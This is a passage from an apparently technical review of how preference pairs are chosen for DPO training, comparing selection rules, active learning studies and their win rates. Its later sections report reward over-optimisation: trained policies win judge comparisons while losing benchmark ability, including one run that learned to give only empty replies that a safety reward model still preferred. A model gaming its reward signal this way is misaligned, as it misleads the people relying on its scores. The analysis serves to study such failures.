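| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 22.92 / 22.57 | 22.74 / 24.59 | 28.19 / 27.95 | 26.28 / 25.24 | 29.71 / 29.44 | 30.03 / 30.46 | 28.64 / 26.54 |
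| Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | 9.61 / 6.69 | 11.58 / 9.51 | 11.12 / 7.87 | 21.11 / 18.63 | 18.88 / 16.25 | 21.67 / 20.01 | 19.92 / 16.45 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct | 22.92 / 22.57 | 31.51 / 31.92 | 34.95 / 34.25 | 35.10 / 34.80 | 33.71 / 32.92 | 36.36 / 36.47 | 32.31 / 32.44 |

Deng and colleagues report that BeeS beats the full set by around 4 points in all four settings. This holds for raw win rates, where the gains are 3.8, 3.9, 3.6 and 4.0 points. The gains in length-controlled (LC) win rate are 2.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 4.1 points, so adjusting for length cuts the advantage by roughly half or more in three of the four settings.

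The selected subsets' LC gains over random subsets are much larger, at 7.2, 7.3, 10.1 and 4.9 points. The full set also beat the random subset in all four settings, by 5 to 8 LC points in three and by less than one in the fourth. Choosing the 6,000 pairs carefully therefore avoided the loss seen with random selection and slightly improved on the full set.

BeeS has its smallest advantage over the better of the two single margins, which it beats by 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.3 points in LC win rate. The researchers ran each configuration only once. But the better margin was the implicit one on UltraFeedback and the external one on Llama-UltraFeedback, and nobody would have known that beforehand. The main benefit of BeeS on this benchmark is therefore that it avoids the risk of picking the wrong margin.

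On UltraFeedback with the Instruct model, the low-gap rule, which is designed to find hard pairs, beat the widest external margins by about two points of length-controlled (LC) win rate, even though the paper argues for wide margins.

### Other models and repeated rounds

Deng and colleagues also tested BeeS on three other Instruct models, but compared it only with the full set. With BeeS, the LC win rate rose from 18.00% to 26.04% for Mistral-7B and from 39.67% to 46.20% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B it barely changed, from 49.99% to 50.20%, although the raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. These runs included no random subset, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of pairs and how much from training on fewer of them.

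The same problem affects the iterative experiments. In iterative DPO, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and the policy trains on those pairs before writing the next batch. The standard version used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The BeeS version kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs per round. After round three, the Instruct policy had an LC win rate of 48.49% and a raw win rate of 54.99% with BeeS, compared with 44.51% and 53.12% for the standard version. The paper's introduction swaps the labels on the two BeeS figures. The Base policy had an LC win rate of 32.31% and a raw win rate of 33.91% with BeeS, compared with 29.03% and 30.86% without it. After the first round, however, the Base policy was slightly worse with BeeS, with an LC win rate of 16.35% compared with 17.64%.

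Dropping three quarters of the new pairs clearly did no harm by the end. Deng and colleagues conclude that data built this way is highly redundant. Training on 5,000 random pairs per round would have been the natural way to test whether redundancy alone explains the result.

They also found that with $\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1, the Instruct model needed only 3,000 BeeS pairs from Llama-UltraFeedback to match the full set. With a smaller $\beta$, each pair keeps a sizeable gradient weight for longer and so contributes more to training. But when they trained the Llama and Mistral Instruct models for two epochs (passes through the data) on 6,000 wide-margin pairs from UltraFeedback with the same small $\beta$, the resulting models sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than ten points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen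 answers dropped from about −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected answers from −600 to −4,600, so the margin kept growing while both answers became less likely. A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch avoided the problem.

### How bad should the rejected answer be?

BeeS selects from existing pairs, but developers who generate their own data must also choose which of a prompt's answers to pair. They usually sample five answers, score them, and pair the highest with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more answers can lower the win rate, even though the best of 200 answers should be better than the best of five. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the LC win rate was 45.23% with five samples per prompt, 46.88% with 20, 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400.

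To find out why, they sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The scores for a prompt roughly followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, they kept seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These form 21 pairings, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. The researchers started from four models, the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they built one dataset per pairing from its own answers and trained a copy of the model on each dataset, which produced 84 policies.

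The design isolates the choice of answers well, because a starting model's 21 datasets all have the same prompts and one pair per prompt. These are the LC win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.75%:

| Rejected answer | Chosen: $\mu-2\sigma$ | Chosen: $\mu-\sigma$ | Chosen: $\mu$ | Chosen: $\mu+\sigma$ | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ | Chosen: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
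| $\mu-2\sigma$ | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| $\mu$ | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | | | | | | 25.94 |

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave a win rate of 43.11%, while pairing the answers two standard deviations above and below the mean gave 48.18%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rejected answer, since keeping the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and replacing only the lowest with the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 48.12%.

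Xiao and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Among the six pairings whose training loss they tracked, the highest and lowest answers had the lowest loss, yet the resulting policy was not the best. They argue that the expected gap between the extremes of $n$ samples grows roughly as

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n},$$

so with a large $n$ the pairs consist of outliers that the policy separates easily. After that, the gradient weight is close to zero and the policy learns nothing more from them.

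This account is plausible but incomplete. The formula uses the gap between the reward model's scores, whereas the DPO loss depends on the policy's implicit rewards, and the two need not grow together. The formula is also symmetrical, so if outliers themselves were the problem, the highest-scored answer should do damage too, and it does none. A more likely reason is that the worst of 200 answers often has a glaring defect, such as being off topic or breaking off into nonsense. A model can easily learn to avoid such defects without learning much about the difference between an ordinary answer and a good one. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

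The advice to reject the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ is also more precise than the evidence supports. With a chosen answer at $\mu+2\sigma$, rejecting the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ or $\mu$ gives win rates of 48.18%, 47.73% and 47.81%. The win rate is clearly lower only when the rejected answer is the very worst or nearly as good as the chosen one. The results for $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$, 44.10% and 43.61%, provide little separate evidence because the lowest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the answer closest to either point is usually the lowest one.

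In all four starting models, the best LC win rate came from a rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$. With the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one, moving the rejected answer from the lowest-scoring to $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate by 5.0 points for Llama Instruct, 3.7 for Mistral base, 2.3 for Llama base and only 0.7 for Mistral Instruct. Mistral Instruct was the only model trained with $\beta=0.1$; the others used 0.01. One model is limited evidence, but this fits what Deng and colleagues saw when a small $\beta$ let wide-margin pairs keep updating the policy.

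For the Llama base model, the best gap between the paired answers depends on which of AlpacaEval's two scores is used. By raw win rate, pairing the highest-rated answer with the one at $\mu+\sigma$ worked best, scoring 17.16%, compared with 13.67% for pairing it with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$. By LC win rate, the $\mu-2\sigma$ policy scored higher than the $\mu+\sigma$ policy, at 19.07% compared with 17.58%.

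Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all $n$ answers as the chosen one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one, as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. The lowest of five draws is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but $\mu-\sigma$ works almost as well, so the recipe is still sound. Win rates mostly rose as $n$ went from 5 to 200, but the gain is modest for the effort. With 400 samples, pairing the highest answer with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave Llama Instruct an LC win rate of 49.1%. This is 3.9 points above Xiao and colleagues' own five-sample run, but only 0.9 above the 48.2% that SimPO's developers had published for five samples (SimPO is a variant of DPO).

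### The dispute over hard pairs

The evidence so far favours wide margins, within limits. Two other papers state general principles about difficulty, and the principles contradict each other.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that difficult pairs do harm. They split the dataset randomly in half, train a model with DPO on each half, and measure its loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and define each pair's difficulty as the average of its three losses. The DPO loss on a pair falls as its implicit margin rises, so an "easy" pair is one with a large positive margin. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order from easy to difficult.

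Compared with DPO on the full set, the method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral-7B model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama-3-8B model. The raw win rates rose more, by 16.4 and 9.8 points, which is where the "9–16%" in the paper's summary comes from. The researchers acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. On Arena-Hard, win rates rose from 10.4% to 17.0% for the Mistral model and from 15.9% to 24.1% for the Llama model.

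The full-set figures in that comparison come from the SimPO paper, so the two sides differ in more than the training data. But Gao and colleagues also ran full-set DPO themselves, on four models with three seeds each, using ArmoRM as the judge. When they trained on pairs in order from easy to difficult, the win rate rose, then fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs gave about the same result as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. They did not separately train on a random half.

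Gao and colleagues infer that the most difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test whether these pairs were mislabeled, they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset, and the decline remained. In support of the capacity explanation, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes and estimated that the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

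The flipping test rules out that most of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but many still could be, because flipping all of them would correct the wrong labels and spoil the right ones. Deng and colleagues found that a model trained only on the most negative pairs fits them quickly, so such pairs can't be beyond its capacity in any simple sense. They are difficult in that a model that has learned from the rest of the data gets them wrong, which can happen because a pair is subtle, is mislabelled or reflects a minority taste.

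Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They compute implicit margins with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has already had preference training, rank all pairs from the lowest margin upwards, and keep the first 10%. They then train a different model, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, the LC win rates were:

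| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random, 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs) | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork (77,000) | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000) | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow (100,000) | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The gains over random are 0.9 to 1.3 points in LC win rate and 0.8 to 2.0 points in raw win rate. They are consistent across datasets, but small enough that ordinary variation between runs could explain them.

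The theoretical case for the rule is incomplete. Qi and colleagues point out that if margins are never negative, both the gradient weight and the uncertainty about which answer is better are largest at a margin of zero. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so the most negative come first, and by their own account negative margins indicate a reversed preference and are undesirable. The gradient argument also concerns the margin of the policy in training, which is zero for every pair at the start. A small margin in the selecting model therefore does not guarantee a large gradient in Tulu 3.

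### Can opposite rules both have won?

Selected subsets of preference data can outperform the baselines they are tested against. They did so in three studies on UltraFeedback, each of which used its own baselines. The table gives the studies' length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Scores in different columns can't be compared reliably because the judges and training settings differed.

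| | BeeS | Selective DPO | Smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Source of implicit margins | 3B model tuned on 2,000 of the dataset's pairs | models tuned on half of the dataset | 8B model with earlier preference training |
| Model trained | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned |
| Starting model | 9.6 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Random subset of equal size | 12.3 | none | 17.5 |
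| Full set | 17.3 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| Selected subset | 19.5 | 24.9 | 18.4 |

The results for the random subsets differ more than anything else in the table, though both subsets contain about 6,000 pairs from the same collection. In one study, the random subset scored five points below the full set, so a good selection rule could have improved on it substantially. In the other, it raised Tulu 3's score by 15 points and came within a point of the full set. Any sensible subset would probably have done about as well there, so a win of 0.9 points is weak evidence that models learn more from hard pairs.

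When Deng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, the win rate was 37%, against 83% for random pairs. If Qi and colleagues' rule picked the same pairs, it should have done as badly, so its random-like performance still needs explaining.

One possible reason is that the two teams' implicit margins measure different things. A model tuned on a sample of UltraFeedback has learned that dataset's preferences, so a negative margin means that a pair contradicts the rest of the data. A model with earlier preference training has learned preferences from other data, so a negative margin may only mean that the dataset's labeller had different preferences. Qi and colleagues tried three selecting models, from the Llama, Gemma and Tulu families, and got similar results with all of them. However, all three models had already been tuned, and the comparison measured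 the accuracy of reward models trained on the Skywork data rather than win rates.

The share of pairs selected also matters. The collapse involved 2,000 pairs, about 3% of the dataset, whereas Qi and colleagues kept 10%. Their tests on SHP suggest that the pairs with the very lowest margins are harmful there too. A reward model trained on the lowest 5% of margins had an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, since 5% of SHP is still more than 19,000 pairs. Adding the pairs between the fifth and tenth percentiles seems to have offset the harm.

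Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO, and it never beat the random subset on LC win rate. On UltraFeedback it scored 16.7%, against 17.5% for random pairs. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues keep 50% and warn that keeping only the very easiest pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also say the method favours pairs on which a reward model is confident, which is not part of Gao and colleagues' procedure. In the 6,000-pair comparison, a similar rule, which chose the pairs with the widest implicit margins, beat random pairs from UltraFeedback by seven LC points.

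The evidence for selecting wide margins is stronger than the evidence for selecting small ones. Pairs with wide margins have beaten random subsets by large amounts in several settings, with a notable failure on TL;DR, and training only on the pairs with the most negative margins has done serious damage wherever it was tried. The win-rate evidence for small margins consists of differences of about one point with a single starting model. Qi and colleagues found larger gains, of 1.3 to 4.0 points over a random 10%, in the accuracy of reward models trained on the same four datasets, but those models score answers rather than write them. A direct test would keep the Tulu 3 model and the model used to select its data, and train on the 10% of pairs with the widest margins as well as the 10% with the smallest.

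## Does active selection beat random sampling, and what does the win rate leave out?

In nearly all the comparisons so far, the labels already existed or a reward model supplied them cheaply, but active preference learning is meant for cases where labels are expensive. Muldrew and colleagues introduced it for DPO in 2024 and found that it beat random sampling. In 2026, Oh and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a larger budget, and random sampling usually did at least as well.

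### The original method

The full version of the algorithm uses both the entropy of the policy's answers and the gap between implicit rewards:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts.
2. Sample eight answers to each prompt from the current policy, estimate the entropy, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Sample two answers to each remaining prompt and compute the gap between their implicit rewards.
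4. Send the 128 pairs with the widest gaps to the labeller.
5. Train on all the pairs labelled so far, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

On the Reddit posts, step 1 draws 8,192 prompts and step 2 keeps 2,048, so one post in 64 reaches the labeller. Muldrew and colleagues compared this version with random sampling and with each measure alone. They used two models of about 800 million parameters, ran every configuration with nine seeds, and had GPT-4 judge answers to 1,024 test prompts. The policy's film reviews competed with the starting model's, and its summaries with human-written ones. These are the win rates in percent:

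| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Widest gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Most of the benefit comes from selecting by the gap between implicit rewards. Entropy adds little and requires eight extra samples per prompt, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone. As labels accumulate, that method's lead over random sampling shrinks from six points to two on film reviews but grows from one point to four on summaries, so it is unclear even from the original results whether the advantage lasts.

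### The same rule with newer models

Oh and colleagues tested the combined rule on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 10,000 examples each from UltraFeedback and from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's dialogues, and fine-tuned the models on the chosen responses. Then they ran 625 steps of online DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a labeller marks the better one in each selected pair, and the policy is updated. They kept training the same policy throughout, whereas Muldrew and colleagues returned to the starting model after every batch of labels.

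Six models served as judges. DeBERTa is an older reward model that the researchers picked because it is weak. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Beaver-7B is a reward model meant for safety. The other three were GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The paper's method section mentions a separate judge for evaluation, but in the experiments section the same model labels the pairs and judges the results.

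Win rates compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. Each cell below gives the average win rate over three seeds for random sampling, then for active selection. A dagger marks policies whose average score on seven standard question-answering benchmarks fell by more than five points.

| Data and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
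| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9† / 75.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7† / 96.5 | 97.9† / 96.7 | 78.9† / 97.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
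| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9† | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9† / 53.4 | 42.6† / 61.5† | 53.0† / 56.0† |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B cover only UltraFeedback with the GPT-5 judges. Random sampling had win rates of 54.7% with GPT-5, 58.1% with GPT-5-mini and 53.4% with GPT-5-nano, compared with 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1% for active selection. Active selection's win rates were close to 50%, so the policies trained with it were no better than the model they started from.

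Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no advantage, but their results support the stronger claim that random sampling usually does better. Of the 27 comparisons, 19 have no dagger on either side. Random sampling leads in 15 of these, by as much as 20 points, and active selection never leads by more than two. A weak labeller can't be the reason, because random sampling won all six comparisons in which a GPT-5 model did the labelling. Active selection's clearest loss was with Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where it reached 66.4% and random sampling reached 85.1%, each with a standard deviation across seeds of only about one point.

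Active selection leads random sampling by more than five points of win rate in five comparisons. In all five, the policies trained on randomly sampled data had lost 9 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average. In the main example, Gemma-2B on harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random sampling, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and did not change with active selection. Two runs with no loss and one that lost about 28 points would produce roughly that average and spread. With DeBERTa as the judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points with random sampling and 0.4 with active selection.

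The researchers suggest that active selection may help protect against such collapses, though not enough to justify the extra resources it requires. Even this protection is doubtful, because it appears on the harmlessness data, but on UltraFeedback with Skywork, active selection failed to prevent collapse in two of three models. With DeBERTa on the same data, Llama collapsed under active selection but not with random pairs. Each configuration had only three seeds, so one bad run can produce either pattern.

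Active selection takes more computing time. One cycle of sampling, selecting and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random sampling, a 20.2-fold difference. How much this matters depends on what labels cost. At the 30 cents per human comparison that AlpacaEval's developers reported, saving one label would pay for the extra 172 seconds if GPU time costs less than about $6 an hour. Labels from a reward model cost so little that needing fewer of them saves almost nothing.

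### Two studies in which active selection won

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the gap in implicit rewards with a gap in gradients. The gradient of an implicit reward $\hat r$ is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that reward fastest. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla \hat r(x,y_1)-\nabla \hat r(x,y_2),$$

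where the matrix $V$ accumulates the gradient differences of all the pairs selected so far. Dividing by $V$ discounts directions that earlier pairs have already covered. Suppose gradients had only two dimensions, and $V$ was 10 along the first and 1 along the second. A pair whose gradient difference has length 1 along the first dimension would score 0.32, and one along the second would score 1. The rule therefore also favours diversity, which the reward gap ignores.

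Lin and colleagues prove that this quantity bounds the error in the model's estimate of how much better one response is than the other. The proof covers very wide, fully connected networks. They acknowledge that it is missing a step for transformers, the kind of network language models use. In practice, they compute gradients for a small set of added parameters, compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers and scale the results to equal length.

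The ActiveDPO paper trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers. In each round, it generated 3,000 candidate pairs from 1,000 prompts and selected 50. The ActiveDPO method generally reached a higher average reward than random sampling and two other active methods. The selection rule from Muldrew and colleagues did well on Gemma-2B but fell below random sampling on Llama-2-7B.

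A reward model labelled the data in these experiments, and the average reward is that model's average score on answers to 100 prompts. For WebGPT, it was the same DeBERTa model that Oh and colleagues chose as their weak judge. A higher reward on WebGPT therefore shows that the policy learned from few labels to write answers that DeBERTa scores highly. ActiveDPO also mostly leads in win rate against the starting model in the last few rounds, but the study includes no benchmarks of general ability.

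Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of an imperfect score by testing on problems with known answers. Their method, CoAct, buys 300 labels in each of four rounds, half for problems with inconsistent answers and half for unfamiliar-looking problems with consistent ones. GPT-5 labels the pairs with the correct answer in front of it. After the last round, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model and test | Random | Entropy | Narrowest gap | Entropy, then narrowest gap | CoAct |
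|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, and WebInstruct, as used here, contains physics problems. CoAct beats random sampling in all six rows, by 1 to 10 points. The gains of 13, 8 and 13 points in the paper's summary are larger because they compare CoAct with the untrained models.

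But most of CoAct's advantage comes from training on data that the other methods don't get. It labels pairs itself when its answers agree, and it writes new problems modelled on ones it has solved. On GSM8K, the Llama model trained on about 900 to 1,100 pairs per round, of which only 300 had bought labels. When Xu and colleagues ran CoAct on the bought labels alone, Llama's accuracy fell to 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct. That is 1.8 points above random sampling on GSM8K, equal to it on MATH and 3.9 points above it on WebInstruct, whose test set has only 156 problems. The entropy-and-gap rule scored higher on all three tests.

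The selection did find mistakes. Among the pairs it picked for looking unfamiliar, GPT-5 marked the model's own label wrong more than 80% of the time. Finding and correcting confident errors evidently isn't enough to produce a large gain.

The "preference certainty" baseline in this study also differs from the rule it is named after. Xu and colleagues attribute it to Muldrew and colleagues, but they select the pairs with the *lowest* certainty, whereas the original rule selects those with the highest. Choosing pairs on which the policy has almost no preference beat random sampling in four of the six rows, but this isn't evidence for or against the original rule.

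### Why the results disagree

| | Original method | ActiveDPO | CoAct | Newer replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | up to 768 | 50 per round | 1,200 | about 10,000 |
| Labeller | GPT-4 | reward model | GPT-5 with correct answers | reward models, GPT-5 family |
| Main measure | win rate | average reward | accuracy | win rate, benchmark accuracy |
| Original rule against random | ahead by 1 to 6 points | depends on model | not tested | mostly behind |

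The total of 10,000 pairs comes from 625 steps of 64 pairs each, with each pair used in four updates. This is more than ten times as many as Muldrew and colleagues used. Choosing well matters most when labels are scarce, because a large random sample will contain most of the useful pairs anyway. Small budgets are also more realistic when people have to write the labels.

Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that newer models have learned so much in pretraining that preference training only needs to steer them slightly, and almost any pair of their own answers will do for that. CoAct's results partly support this, since the methods finished within 1.3 points of each other where Qwen3-4B already solved 88% of the problems before training. But on physics, where the same model started at 36%, the methods differed by up to ten points. The effect of the selection method seems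 to depend on how much room the model has to improve on the task, rather than on how good it is in general.

Neither explanation covers the cases where active selection did much worse. If almost any pair will do, the actively chosen ones should do too.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the original rule might do harm because pairs with a wide gap in implicit reward are useful only when the labeller contradicts the policy, which happens often early in training. Later the policy predicts the labeller's verdicts fairly well, so the rule selects pairs that the policy already gets right. The problem would be smaller with only a few rounds of labelling. This explanation fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose actively trained policies stayed close to 50%. But it doesn't fit the DeBERTa results on harmlessness, where active selection took all three models above 96%, so those policies had clearly changed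 a great deal. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by recording how often the labeller contradicts the policy over 625 steps.

The best preference pairs may also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each on the same three sets of preference pairs. One set produced the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. A selection rule that works for one starting model may therefore fail for another. This is a reason to distrust any general conclusion about active selection, including a negative one.

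### High win rates with falling ability

The daggers in the earlier table mark a problem that may not show up in the win rate. Oh and colleagues report that, with DeBERTa as the judge on harmlessness data, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing more than ten points of benchmark accuracy. One damaged Llama policy answered a question about what naphthalene does by saying that an election had not been rigged.

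The averages can combine very different runs. Over three runs, Llama's random baseline had an average win rate of 73.7% and lost an average of 11.5 points of accuracy. The standard deviation of the win rates was 38.7 points. Because no win rate can exceed 100%, two runs must have scored above 90% and one about 29%. The accuracy losses were just as uneven, so one run probably lost around 30 points. If that was the run with the 29% win rate, its win rate did reflect the loss of accuracy.

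Qwen3-1.7B is a clearer example. Across three runs, its random baseline won an average of 97.9% of comparisons (standard deviation 1.3 points) and lost an average of 5.3 points of accuracy (standard deviation 1.5). These standard deviations are small enough that all three runs must have lost accuracy while winning almost every comparison.

The most extreme case is a Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge. Oh and colleagues tracked its answers to 16 prompts:

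| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

By the end, the policy was producing only empty replies, and the judge still preferred it to the starting model. A likely reason is that many prompts in the harmlessness data invite harmful replies, and an empty reply contains nothing harmful.

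### Over-optimisation

That run is an example of over-optimisation, in which training on an imperfect score first improves what the score is supposed to measure and then makes it worse. Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose the starting model gives a mediocre answer 70% of the time, a good answer 29% of the time and an empty one 1% of the time. Their true quality is 5, 8 and 0. A reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the empty answer a 9. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the starting model:

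| Policy | Share of empty answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| $\beta=2$ | 4% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 20% | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 84% | 8.8 | 1.3 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, so the score and the quality rise together. The reward model's error affects only one in a hundred of the starting model's answers, so a test on those answers would hardly detect it. Further training makes the misjudged answer common. Because the score never falls, it can't show when quality peaked.

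A win rate has the same weakness if the judge shares the labeller's errors, as it certainly does when the two are the same model. A selection strategy with a higher win rate may therefore have taught the policy more about good answers, or it may have taken the policy further along the path in the table. Oh and colleagues found a mild version of this with GPT-5-mini on harmlessness. For all three models, random sampling had the higher win rate, but active selection had the better benchmark accuracy, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

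### The same trade-off within DPO

The choice of data is not the only thing that moves a policy along this path. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, kept the data fixed and varied the training settings. They trained four models with DPO, mostly on UltraFeedback, using three values of $\beta$ for five epochs each. They then measured average accuracy on ten benchmarks and the length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval's prompts, averaged over two judges. The table compares each model's most accurate DPO policy with the one that had the highest win rate:

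| Starting model | Most accurate policy: accuracy / win rate | Highest win rate: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 33.1 / 6.2 | 32.8 / 16.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 36.6 / 57.1 | 35.0 / 71.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7 / 46.6 | 43.7 / 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2 / 64.0 | 57.4 / 64.5 |

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing the settings by win rate rather than by accuracy raises win rate by 4.9 points and lowers accuracy by 3.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raises win rate by half a point and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from how the policies were picked. The most accurate policy is by definition at least as accurate as any other, so some gap would appear even if the two measures were unrelated. This effect could easily explain the differences for the two smallest models.

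Some of the damage did show up in win rates. With the smallest $\beta$, the Llama-3.2-1B policy's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% as training went on.

Najafi and Fyshe present these results to support their own method, MMPO, which kept more accuracy in some of the smaller models and hardly reacted to $\beta$. There is a simple reason for the second finding. MMPO gives the chosen and rejected responses scores $s_w$ and $s_l$, each consisting of the policy's log-probability plus a term that doesn't change during training. It then maximises the sum of two expressions:

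$$\log\left(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\right)+\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)=s_w.$$

The second expression equals $s_w$ minus the first, so the rejected response cancels out. This leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and $\beta$ has no effect on its gradient. On Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning this way reached a win rate of 67.3%, compared with 51.5% for the best DPO policy, at about the same accuracy.

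### Which checks reveal the damage

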